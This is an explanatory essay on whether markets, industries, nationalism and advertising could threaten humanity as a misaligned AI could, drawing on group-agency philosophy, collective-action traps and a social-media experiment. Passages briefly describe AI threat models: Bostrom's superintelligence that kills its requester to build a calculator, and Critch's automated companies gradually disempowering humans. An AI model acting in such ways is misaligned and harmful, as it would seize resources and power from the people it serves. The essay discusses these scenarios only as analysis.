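# Distributed Social Systems as Existential Risks: Whether Industries, Markets, Nationalism or Advertising Can Threaten Humanity as an AI Could

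## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

A distributed social system is a lasting pattern of behaviour among many people and organisations that no single person or body controls. Examples include markets, industries, nationalism and the advertising business. Some writers hold that such systems endanger humanity at least as much as an artificial intelligence (AI) with the wrong goals could. Others think the comparison is misleading because markets have no plan and governments have reformed them before. A third group expects the danger to arise when AI takes over running these systems. Western University's *We the Doomers* describes a related split among people who are already pessimistic about AI. A "techno-centric" camp fears artificial agents that plan and act towards goals, while a "socio-centric" camp fears that the public has no say over disruptive technology. The essay traces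 the split to a disagreement about how much agency machines and social institutions have.

A scene in John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939) contains most of the idea. Landowners' representatives drive out to exhausted cotton farms and tell the tenants to leave. They explain that one man on a tractor can replace twelve or fourteen families, and that the bank cannot wait for a better harvest because it dies without constant profits. The tenants object that a bank is only made of men. The representatives answer that it is "something more than men", because it acts as it does even when everyone who works there hates it. Later, a tenant threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to flatten his house. The driver, a neighbour's son earning three dollars a day, replies that another driver would soon take his place. The tenant then proposes shooting the bank's president or directors,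 but the driver has heard that the bank gets its orders from the East, and says there may be nobody to shoot.

A novel is not evidence about banks, and Steinbeck's scene can be read in other ways. Malik (2017), in *It's Not Me, It's the Monster*, presents it as an account of how the evictors justified their actions, which makes the monster an excuse. Steinbeck gives this reading some support when he writes that certain owners worshipped the mathematics of profit because it spared them from thinking and feeling. Just before the tractor knocks his house off its foundation, the tenant argues instead that men made the situation and so can change it, unlike lightning or an earthquake.

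### Terms

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly), and called harms "endurable" if people can recover from them and "terminal" if they cannot. A world war with conventional weapons would not meet his definition of an existential risk, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

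Some outcomes short of extinction also count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom calls it a "crunch" if human life continues but can never develop further, and a "whimper" if an advanced civilisation drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until almost nothing we value remains. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* gives another reason not to define the term by extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

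An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being its direct cause. Rivalry between great powers is a common example, because it raises the chance of a nuclear war, which would be the direct cause.

An agent is something that has goals, forms a picture of its surroundings and acts to achieve those goals. Researchers differ on what counts as one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" broadly, for a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. Newman, Birhane and colleagues, in *AI & Agency*, stress that goal-directed behaviour persists through disturbances and obstacles, unlike the motion of a lifeless object. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* treats markets as technologies that intelligent agents use, and describes humans and other animals as able to perceive a changing world, revise their models of it and set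 new goals. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual.

Optimisation is any process that pushes the world towards some outcomes over others, whether or not a mind directs it. Natural selection is the standard example. The financial system in Steinbeck's novel would be another, because if somebody closes every unprofitable bank, only profitable banks will remain, whatever their staff would prefer.

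Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what is good for the people it affects. AI researchers often define it through human judgement instead. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger, who calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad. That test fails when a system changes the judgement itself, as critics say advertising and nationalism do. The first, wider definition avoids this problem, but it requires someone to say what is good for people independently of what they say they want.

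The AI in the comparison is usually a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In Bostrom's example, the makers of a superintelligence ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills the person who asked and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator.

### Chapman's thesis

The idea has a long history. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man in 1651, and Norbert Wiener compared organisations to machines in 1950. Benjamin Kuipers wrote about corporations as artificial creatures in 2012, Scott Alexander about destructive competition in 2014 and Ted Chiang about capitalism in 2017. In 2021, Andrew Critch described the "robust agent-agnostic process", which continues in the same direction regardless of which people, firms or machines carry it out. The essayist Valentine wrote about the idea in 2022,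 David Runciman and David Chapman did so in 2023, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues wrote about gradual disempowerment in 2025.

Chapman, who holds a doctorate in artificial intelligence, makes the point about agency most directly. His book *Better without AI* is about what he calls "moderate apocalypses", disasters that current and near-future AI could cause. Chapman (2023) argues that agency is a nebulous notion and that removing "real" agency from the story does not seem to remove the danger. He is replying to the many people who dismiss the risk because, they say, machines cannot have real goals or intentions. According to the published summary of his next chapter, in Fluidity's audiobook reading *Diverse Forms Of Agency* (2023), human-like agency is not the only dangerous kind, and people who think it is may overlook AIs that cause agent-like harms in inhuman ways.

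That thesis, as summarised, concerns AIs. Extending it to industries and markets requires the further claim that they too push the world in a harmful direction, much as an inhuman agent would. The disasters in Chapman's book are also at most as bad as the worst wars and oppressions in history, and Bostrom counts even a conventional world war as endurable. So a reader could accept Chapman's point about agency and still deny that any social system poses an existential risk.

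### The argument in six premises

Applied to social systems, the claim breaks down into six premises, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Danger does not require a human-like mind. A plague satisfies this in its simplest form, so the harder question is whether something mindless can do harm that adapts to resistance, as bacteria do when they evolve past a drug. Evidence against the premise would show that the worst harms depend on planning and deception, and that these come only with beliefs and intentions like ours. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* isolates the question by assuming a system with superhuman ability at every important task, and then considers what agency adds. Nobody can grant a market that assumption, so the evidence about markets has to come from what they have done. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website of the book *If Anyone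 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns of errors on both sides: treating an AI as if it were human, and treating it as a "mere machine" and so underrating what it can do.

2. Some social systems pursue ends that differ from their members' good. Harm alone does not establish this. Prices may leave out the damage from carbon emissions, as *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* points out, and a market could do that without pursuing anything. Better evidence would be a direction that persists when most members want another one, and that returns after a disturbance, which is the robustness Newman and colleagues describe. The premise weakens if the supposed direction turns out to be the ordinary choice of a few people who profit from it.

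3. They have no centre to attack. Cases in which a system outlived the removal of its leaders, its largest firms or a whole government would support this. So would repeated failures of reform. A law, tax or treaty that shrank a system and kept it small would count against it, because a system without a centre may still have levers. A carbon tax is one candidate: it puts the missing damage into the price, though a state has to impose it from outside the market.

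4. They alter the judgement of those who would resist. The best evidence would compare similar people with and without exposure to a system and find lasting changes in what they believe or want. Effects that are small or soon fade would weaken the premise. So would signs that people go along with a system knowingly, because they need the money. Steinbeck's driver shows how easy it is to confuse the two. The narrator says that the monster has "goggled his mind", but in conversation the driver understands perfectly well what he is doing and gives his reason: he has children to feed.

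5. They are harder to see than a single adversary. This predicts that people respond later, or less, to a diffuse harm than to an equally large one with a culprit. The centuries of published criticism of markets, churches and nations tell against it, at least for the best-known systems. The premise also invites a circular defence in which the lack of alarm becomes proof of how well the danger hides. To avoid that, researchers have to measure the harm separately from how many people have noticed it.

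6. They are powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Support would take the form of a causal path from the system to extinction or permanent loss, including an account of why nobody could recover along the way. History gives some reason for doubt. Bostrom judged that, apart from comet and asteroid impacts, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, and markets, states and religions are far older than that. He also left air pollution and loss of biodiversity off his list of likely causes of extinction. On the other hand, he requires very little for something to count as a risk at all. The first atomic test qualified, because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not. What remains in dispute is how large the risk from social systems is.

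The claim depends most on the last premise. Academic publishing arguably meets the other five, since it rewards papers that do more for careers than for knowledge, nobody runs it, and it shapes its critics' sense of what good work looks like, but it threatens nobody's survival. Some of the premises are also in tension. A system with no centre is hard to attack, but it may also be unable to plan, keep a secret or notice that somebody is dismantling it, and those abilities are part of what makes a superintelligence frightening. Anyone who defends the full claim therefore has to explain how a system can have the advantages of being dispersed without becoming less competent.

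### A strong and a weak conclusion

People often use the same words for two different conclusions. The strong one is that distributed social systems are existential risks in their own right, threatening humanity as an AI could, or more. The weak one is that they are risk factors, which increase risks whose direct cause is something else, such as a nuclear exchange, an engineered virus or an AI.

One way to separate the two conclusions is to ask whether the catastrophe could still happen if the market or ideology remained but the weapon, virus or AI did not exist. If it could not, the case supports only the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is most plausible for Bostrom's slower outcomes, in which a society settles permanently into a poor condition without any single event doing the damage. Even then, "as an AI could" might refer to how bad the outcome would be or to how likely it is.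 A social system might be able to cause an equally bad outcome but be far less likely to do so, and anyone deciding where to put effort needs to know both.

The weak conclusion is easier to defend, but also easier to make trivial, because almost anything is a risk factor if described broadly enough. Most people's failure to take existential risks seriously is arguably a factor in all of them, but saying so is of little use. A useful version has to specify a particular system, which catastrophe it makes more likely, and by how much, after subtracting any protection the system provides. This protection may be large. According to Blake Smith's review in the *Literary Review*, Runciman thinks that states and corporations are themselves artificial intelligences, and that in the coming years they will be our best means of restraining the new kind.

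The weak conclusion also does not need all six premises. A system can raise the risk of catastrophe even if it has obvious centres and is not hidden. Two governments led the nuclear arms race, and Bostrom notes that it happened even though people had predicted it.

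## Are industries, markets and nations agents?

Political scientists often model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union, each choosing its moves based on its goals and what it expects the other to do. Economists model firms in much the same way. These models could be just a convenient way of describing what presidents, generals and managers do, or the states and firms could be agents themselves. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation with the right internal structure is an agent in its own right, with goals and judgements that can differ from those of its members.

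### Group agents

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) uses the usual definition of an agent as something that has goals and beliefs about its surroundings and can act on the two together. None of this requires a brain, and List thinks agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware". He regards a group agent as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of circuits.

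His argument that group agents exist has two steps. First, we cannot make sense of what some organisations do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them. Second, if we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, which is also why physicists believe in electromagnetic fields. The argument covers only collectives that we cannot explain in another way. This excludes the pedestrians on a street. It also excludes workers on strike, even though they cooperate on purpose, because their individual decisions explain the strike.

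"The firm believes" does not always mean "most of the directors believe", though a sceptic could reply that it is only shorthand for that. For example, a board of three might vote on whether their product is harmful, whether they must withdraw it if it is harmful, and whether they must withdraw it.

| | The product is harmful | If it is harmful, we must withdraw it | We must withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
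| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. B thinks the product is harmful but that a warning label would be enough. C would withdraw a harmful product but doubts that this one is harmful. Together, however, their majority views are inconsistent, because most directors think that the product is harmful, most think that the firm must withdraw it if it is harmful, and most think that the firm need not withdraw it. Pettit (2003) calls this the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. It arises when different majorities support the two premises and the people who belong to both majorities (here only A) are a minority.

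Any consistent position the board takes includes a judgement that two of the three directors reject. If it lets the votes on the premises decide, it withdraws the product against the wishes of B and C. If it keeps the product on sale, it has to reject a premise that two directors support.

A discussion club could tolerate the contradiction, but a firm has to decide whether its factory will keep producing, and may have to defend the decision to a regulator or a court. The firm cannot avoid the problem by never voting on reasons because, as Pettit points out, a group that decides one issue at a time will eventually face a question that its earlier decisions have already settled. Requiring unanimity would prevent contradictions, but would leave the group unable to decide many pressing matters.

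List and Pettit proved a general version of this in 2002. For propositions connected as these are, no voting rule can do all of the following:

- accept every combination of views that individual members could consistently hold;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group views;
- give every member equal weight;
- decide each proposition only by the members' votes on that proposition, and in the same way for all of them.

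They prefer to give up the last requirement, so that the group's view on one question can depend on votes about others. The group can then make a decision that no member supports. In one of Pettit's examples, three worker-owners consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the protection would work and whether they could bear the loss of pay. Each answers no to a different question, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each question gets two yes votes, so a chairperson who derives the decision from the majority answers will announce that the company is making the sacrifice.

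A gap between a group's judgement and its members' judgements is not necessarily bad. In the case of the three directors, it takes a harmful product off the market. The gap also does not show that the group thinks separately from its members, because members can foresee the result and vote accordingly. Suppose the board votes only on the premises and B badly wants to keep the product on sale. B can vote that the product is harmless while believing the opposite. The board then records, by two votes to one, that the product is harmless, although two of its three directors think it harmful. An observer needs to know what B wants to predict that outcome, and would get it wrong by treating the board as a rational agent that forms beliefs from the evidence.

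There is also little evidence about how often the dilemma matters in practice. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test, based on the force of a court's past decisions as precedents. If premises that only a minority of the judges supported had as much force as reasoning that a majority supported, this would suggest that the court had a mind of its own. The test found no such break between the group's attitudes and its members'. The philosophical dispute continues. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's experiments, in which individuals align their intentions with one another's.

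### Corporations and the textbook definition

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, came to a similar conclusion from artificial intelligence. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) starts from the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading textbook, where an agent is anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Kuipers adds that an intelligent agent must store knowledge and draw inferences from it, and he argues that corporations do both. Some of a corporation's knowledge is in databases, reports and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of the staff, including a shared sense of how people do things there. Some inference happens through fixed business processes. In other cases, one person makes a decision and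 colleagues check it against the corporation's goals before anyone acts on it.

Kuipers's best example is Apple, which fired its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. He argues that this could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He accepts that one could also describe the firing as a political struggle among senior managers, but he sees that struggle as how the corporation made its decision, much as competition between neurons can settle which of them becomes active. He makes an exception for tiny companies, whose agency he considers indistinguishable from that of their founders.

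Kuipers does not think that corporations are people. They are probably not conscious, so they cannot feel the shame and guilt through which social pressure restrains humans, and any conscience has to come from their staff. He also questions the common belief that the law forces companies to put profit above everything else. As he reads American court decisions, directors may consider employees, customers and the environment as long as they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. If he is right, people partly choose a company's goal and could change it.

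His category of "corporate entities" includes unions, governments and churches. To belong to it, a body must be able to own property, sign contracts and stand trial. Neither nationalism nor a market can do any of these things. The textbook definition of an agent is looser, but even a thermostat satisfies it, so meeting it does not prove much.

### Agency as a matter of prediction

Dennett (1981) proposed a more demanding test in *True Believers*. He argued that anything whose behavior we can predict reliably and extensively using the "intentional stance" really does have beliefs and desires. To take this stance, we assume that the thing is a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. This differs from predicting a thing's behavior from physics, or from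 what its makers designed it to do, as we can with an alarm clock.

An obvious objection to Dennett's intentional stance is that it would count everything as an agent. Even a lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett answers that the stance adds nothing in this case, because we already knew the lectern would not move. It adds a great deal in chess, where a player usually has many legal moves but only about half a dozen are worth considering, and we find those by asking what the player wants.

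A second objection is that a good enough physicist would not need the stance, so agency would be a product of our ignorance. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He argues that they would still miss something real, because countless other movements by other people would have had the same effect on the market. The same reasoning applies to Steinbeck's bank. Someone who tracked only the driver flattening the tenant's house would not know that the house would have come down whoever was driving.

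Dennett holds that having beliefs just means being predictable in this way, while List treats such predictability as good evidence, but not proof, that the three conditions hold. The difference matters for markets, which might behave as if they had a goal even if nothing in them represents one.

On either view, agency comes in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* lists seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent: representing its surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of its options, deciding, planning, learning from surprises and acting without outside control. A sponge larva cannot plan, but unlike a drifting grain of sand, it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef. The table below covers four simpler questions about social systems.

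| | Goals | Decision procedure | Memory | Way to correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | Yes. Owners and directors set them. | Yes. The board votes and managers give orders. | Yes. Files, staff skills and company culture. | Yes. Accounts, audits and the power to dismiss managers. |
| An industry with a trade association | Some. Members agree on a few aims, such as lighter regulation. | For the association only. Each firm sets its own prices and output. | Yes. The association's records and those of its members. | Partial. The association can change course, but firms may ignore it or leave. |
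| A market | None of its own. Buyers and sellers have theirs. | None. Prices result from separate trades. | Slight. Prices and contracts carry traces of earlier trades. | Partial. Traders who misjudge prices lose money, but costs outside the price go uncorrected. |
| The advertising business | No common goal. Each company wants revenue. | None for the whole. | Large but scattered. Customer data and the results of past campaigns. | Fast but narrow. Advertisers drop what fails to sell, whatever its effect on the public. |
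| Nationalism | Vague. Followers want independence or prestige and argue about what these mean. | None, except in parties and governments that act in its name. | Strong. Schools, monuments, songs and histories. | Weak. Rivals and later generations revise it, but nobody has the job of checking its results. |

The firm is the only clear agent in the table. The trade association could be another, since its members vote and its executives must follow a charter. It gives an industry some ability to act, but only on the matters the association handles.

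Treating a market as an agent adds little to prediction. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* describes, noted that an early frost correlates with a change in the price of wheat. The price changes because the harvest is smaller and buyers compete harder for it. Saying that the market wanted a higher price would not improve this explanation. Hayek also described how a path forms in a wood. Each walker takes the easiest route and makes it slightly easier for the next, which eventually creates a path nobody planned. Advertising resembles the path, but it improves much faster because advertisers constantly compare results.

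Nations are distinct from states. Pettit distinguishes groups that share a purpose from groups that share only a trait, such as a language, that affects how members treat one another. A nation without institutions is closer to a language group. Once its members form a political party, they have to agree on a programme and face the same dilemma as the three directors. List counts states as agents, so a sentence such as "France will retaliate" can be literally true of the French state without being true of French nationalism.

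The collectives with the best claim to be agents all have a board, an executive or a government, but a distributed social system is by definition one that nobody controls. Evidence about firms therefore does not carry over to the markets in which they compete, which makes the larger argument harder to support.

### Egregores

Some contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, go further. They use the word "egregore" for a collective that seems to act like a being in its own right. The word comes from Western occultism, where it means a spirit that arises from the thoughts of a group. LessWrong's page *Egregores* gives "America" and "Microsoft" as examples. An egregore does not need legal recognition or definite members, and it often acts against the interests of the people in it, as a parasite does. The page describes egregores as "programs that run on groups of people"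 and keep themselves going to some degree.

Treating an ideology as an agent may be useful even if it has no desires. Biologists can say that a virus "wants" to spread without meaning it literally. The shorthand works because the variants we encounter are mostly the ones that spread well. If versions of an ideology vary, people pass them on, and the versions that keep their followers outlast the others, then we could predict how the ideology will develop by asking what would help it survive. This approach applies to nationalism, which Kuipers's legal definition leaves out. The page also notes that our own minds consist of neurons. No neuron understands English, though people do, so a group might intend an outcome even if none of its members does.

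The comparison with neurons shows only that a mind can be made of parts without minds. To show that a particular group is a mind, somebody would have to find the structure that stores its information and turns it into decisions, as Kuipers tried to do for corporations. The concept of an egregore also becomes too broad when LessWrong's contributors apply it to "Moloch", their name for all failures of coordination taken together. Overfishing and arms races may have a similar structure, but they share no memory or decisions. If Moloch is behind every collective failure, treating it as an agent doesn't help predict any particular one, so it fails Dennett's test for the same reason as the lectern.

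### Who is responsible?

Methodological individualists object to more than the occult vocabulary. The sociologist Max Weber, who gave their doctrine its classic form in 1922, accepted everyday remarks about what a state or company is planning. But he held that sociologists must explain such bodies through the acts of individual people, because only individuals act for reasons that we can understand. Jon Elster, quoted in *Methodological individualism today* (2012), considered this "trivially true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, the sociologist Émile Durkheim, by contrast, looked for the cause of a social fact in earlier social facts and not in individual minds.

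Even if Elster is right, an explanation may still be useful without going down to individuals. J.W.N. Watkins, who defended individualism in the 1950s, allowed for "half-way" explanations, such as one that links inflation to unemployment without mentioning anybody's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the sociologist Lars Udehn's response that being able to explain something through individuals does not mean we should, particularly if the half-way explanation is enough for our purposes.

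The moral form of the objection is harder to dismiss. If only people act, then saying that "the bank" evicted the tenants shields whoever signed the papers from blame. Malik made this complaint about Steinbeck's landowners. The law can make the problem worse because, as Kuipers observes, people can easily set up dummy corporations to hide who is responsible.

The reply is that prediction and responsibility are separate questions. We might predict a firm's behaviour best by treating it as an agent and still blame its managers for what it does. List names three roles that make members responsible: carrying out the group's actions knowingly, willingly and without coercion; authorising those actions, as directors, owners and regulators do; and designing the organisation. On this account, the bank's directors in Steinbeck's story are responsible. The tractor driver is a harder case, because he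 knows what he is doing but may not be free to refuse.

List expects that the blame that falls on individuals will sometimes be less than the whole harm warrants. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) supports making corporations themselves liable, even under criminal law, to close such gaps. A market cannot be put on trial, so responsibility for its harms has to fall on people and organisations, including those who wrote its rules and those who could change them.

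### Which claims need an agent

The argument's first premise, that something can be dangerous without a human-like mind, holds even if industries, markets and nations are not agents. Unpriced pollution harms people whether or not the market has goals. Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes would also be dangerous without being agents, since they continue in the same direction whoever carries them out.

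Other claims do depend on agency. Somebody can deliberately conceal a danger only if they know about it and want others not to know, so a writer who accuses an industry of deliberate concealment should be able to name the firms or trade association responsible. Planning requires something that represents a future state and chooses actions to reach it. Traders make forecasts, and market prices may reflect them, but nobody has combined those forecasts into a plan for the whole market.

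A system can sometimes adapt to opposition without being an agent. Bacteria evolve resistance to a drug without foreseeing anything, and a market can get round a new tax in a similar way, as sellers try different things and copy whatever works. But this kind of adaptation begins only after the drug or tax has started to have an effect. Lobbying against a tax before anyone has drafted it takes an agent, such as a firm or a trade association, that can foresee the tax and wants to prevent it.

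## How can a system harm people when nobody in it wants the harm?

### A trap with ten firms

Imagine ten firms around a lake. Each can pay 10 a year for a safeguard that is worth 3 a year to every firm, including itself. If all ten pay, each receives 30 for its 10 and gains 20. But a firm that pays alone gets only 3 back and loses 7, so each has a reason not to pay. This is a collective trap, in which each participant acts sensibly and all end up worse off than if they had acted together.

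| How many of the other nine pay | Result for a firm that pays | Result for a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7 | 0 |
| Three | 2 | 9 |
| All nine | 20 | 27 |

Whatever the others do, a firm is 7 better off if it keeps its money. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays and each ends up with 0 instead of 20. It would help if the firms cared about one another, but not if someone explained the arithmetic, which they have already done. A firm that valued its neighbours' profits a little more than a quarter as much as its own would pay even if nobody else did, because paying 10 would leave it 7 worse off but bring the other nine a total of 27.

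A rule would also work. If a regulator fines each firm 8 for not paying, paying becomes cheaper, all ten gain 20 and nobody is fined. Every firm should therefore vote for the fine, and we can use this to test the excuse that Malik found in Steinbeck's landowners. A manager who says that competition leaves no choice ought to welcome a rule that binds all competitors equally. If the firm lobbies against such a rule, it probably prefers the current situation.

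The best-known general account of these traps is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). When people compete for one thing, sooner or later somebody finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. The others have to do the same or lose. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. Then one farmer switches his filter off and earns $999, and others copy him. Once 300 have done so, even the farms without filters earn only the $700 they made when everyone ran one. But none of them has a reason to switch back, since running a filter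 costs a farmer $300 and saves him only $1. A voluntary pact has the same problem, because each farmer earns the most if everyone else signs and he doesn't.

The fish farmers' trap is harder to escape than the ten firms' because there are more farmers. Each firm gets back a tenth of the benefit from the money it spends, while each farmer gets back a thousandth.

### Markets, nations and advertisers

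Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a trade an externality. The standard example is the damage from carbon emissions. A driver and a petrol station both gain from a sale, and the warming from that one tank of fuel is too small for either of them to notice. The lake example is similar, except that all the fish farmers would be better off with compulsory filters, whereas much of the harm from carbon falls on people who live far away or are not yet born. Some owners of coal mines may do better in a warming world than under a strict climate treaty, so, unlike the fish farmers, they have good reason to oppose the rule that would help everyone else.

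Competition within an industry can have the same effect on its workers. Alexander describes a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more, but would then have to raise his prices and lose his customers to cheaper rivals. Many of those rivals may also want to pay their workers more.

Between nations, the trap is called the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. Two neighbouring countries each want only to be safe, but neither can be sure what the other intends, and tanks that could stop an invasion could also carry one out. When one country buys tanks, the other feels less safe and buys some too. Both have spent money, and neither is safer. Alexander writes that large countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defence.

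A fish farmer gains by cheating even if he knows that everyone else is honest, but a country that wants only safety does not. If it could be certain that its neighbour had disarmed, it would rather save the money than arm. Inspections may be enough to provide that certainty. A country that hopes to dominate its neighbour is more like the fish farmer, because an honest neighbour only makes cheating more attractive. The dilemma is hard in large part because outsiders often can't tell which kind of country they are dealing with.

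Nationalism can make the security dilemma harder to escape, though the dilemma can arise without it. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who disobeys, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Everybody hates the system, but each person obeys for fear of the others, who obey for the same reason. A milder version can arise in a nationalist movement if people who privately want peace denounce moderates as traitors to avoid suspicion. In both cases, fear of punishment keeps people in the trap, although punishment would get the ten firms out of theirs.

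Advertising can leave the advertisers themselves worse off. Suppose two soft-drink makers each earn 50, and a campaign costs 10 and takes 20 in profit from a rival that does not advertise. If only one advertises, it earns 60 and its rival earns 30. If both do, the campaigns cancel out and each earns 40. Each earns more by advertising whatever the other does, so both advertise, and each earns 10 less than if neither had.

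That result holds only if campaigns just move customers from one brand to another. If they persuade more people to drink sugary drinks, both makers may profit, and neither will want a truce. The extra sugar then harms the drinkers' teeth and health. Critics who call advertising wasteful usually have the first case in mind, while those who call it harmful have the second. The companies might welcome a ban on advertising in the first case but would fight it in the second.

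### Selection

In all these cases, people look at their options and choose. A system can also drift in a harmful direction when nobody changes their behaviour.

Suppose an industry is split equally between careful firms, which grow by 5% a year, and careless firms, which grow by 8% because they spend less on safety. After 50 years, the careful firms are about 11.5 times their original size and the careless ones about 47 times. The careful firms' share of the industry has fallen from 50% to about 20%, and after a century it would be below 6%. Every careful firm has prospered and no manager has become more reckless, so someone who interviewed the managers each year might wrongly conclude that the industry was as safe as before.

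*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* argues that this kind of process makes Alexander's essay more than a restatement of ordinary collective action problems. The post models Alexander's traps with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well become more common whether or not anyone has reasoned about them. Selection also explains why persuading individuals may achieve little. If half the careless managers became careful, the careful share would jump to 75% and then start to fall again.

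How much this matters depends on how much it costs firms to be careful. If careful and careless firms started with equal shares of an industry, and the careful ones grew by 7.9% a year and the careless ones by 8%, the careful firms would still have 49% of the industry after 50 years. Most real firms can absorb some extra expense, and customers or staff may reward the careful ones. Many arguments about ruthless competition assume instead that even a small expense would put a firm out of business.

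Accidents can also reverse the drift. If they destroyed just under 3% of the careless firms' value each year, the two groups would grow equally fast, which is one reason for making companies pay for the damage they cause. But this works only if careless firms lose more than careful ones, because selection acts on differences between firms. A disaster that ruined all of them at once would not reverse the drift.

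### The walk to the restaurant

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives a group of people walking to a restaurant as an example of a robust agent-agnostic process. The walk is robust because, if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever happens to be in front picks the route and the rest follow.

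Critch suggests looking for the "control loop" that keeps such a process going. In an economy this is often competitive pressure, which rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, whichever firms are involved. Someone who finds the loop can predict roughly where things are heading without knowing who will take each step. Critch mainly wants to explain how automated companies could gradually push humans out of the economy, but the idea also applies to the ten firms and the fish farms. He advises against treating the process itself as an agent, because he thinks that would cause more confusion than it is worth.

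He claims that changing one participant can be harder than changing the whole arrangement. If you want to keep one friend away from a restaurant, it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else. A friend who stays behind misses both the dinner and the company, whereas a group that goes elsewhere gives up only a particular restaurant. The same is true of the ten firms. Somebody would have to give one firm at least 7 to get it to pay for the safeguard on its own, but each firm would itself hand over up to 20 for a rule that made everyone pay.

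Critch says only that this is sometimes true. Friends on a pavement can agree in a minute, but thousands of firms in dozens of countries cannot. Reaching and enforcing an agreement may well cost the participants more than they would gain from it. He thinks it is valuable, and probably necessary, both to improve the individual participants and to reduce the pressure on all of them.

### Leaving social media together

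An experiment with American college students provides evidence for a trap of this kind. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Their main sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Both platforms earn their money by selling advertisers access to their users.

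The students answered three questions. How much would someone have to pay you to deactivate your account while everyone else stays? How much would they have to pay you if the other participating students at your university had also been offered money to leave? Would you pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students, including you, deactivate their accounts?

The answers could have real consequences. For the question about leaving by oneself, a computer generated an offer, and a student selected for the study would get it only if they had already accepted a lower one. Asking for more than the account was worth to them could only make the student miss a good offer. For the other two questions, the researchers promised to carry out a large-scale deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

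| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others have also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

The bottom row indicates that TikTok makes its average user worse off, although the top row alone would suggest that it makes users considerably better off. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that the usual method compares using the app with being the only person without it, when the relevant comparison is with a world where nobody has it. The average user prefers using TikTok to being the only one without it by $55, but prefers having no TikTok on campus to using it by $24. Being the only one without it is therefore roughly $79 worse than nobody on campus having it.

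Critch also describes this pattern. The average student would want $55 to leave TikTok while other students stayed, but would pay $24 to have everybody leave.

To test whether students simply dislike technology, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. The students put a positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5% would prefer a world without them. The researchers also asked users who wished their platform would go away why they kept using it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

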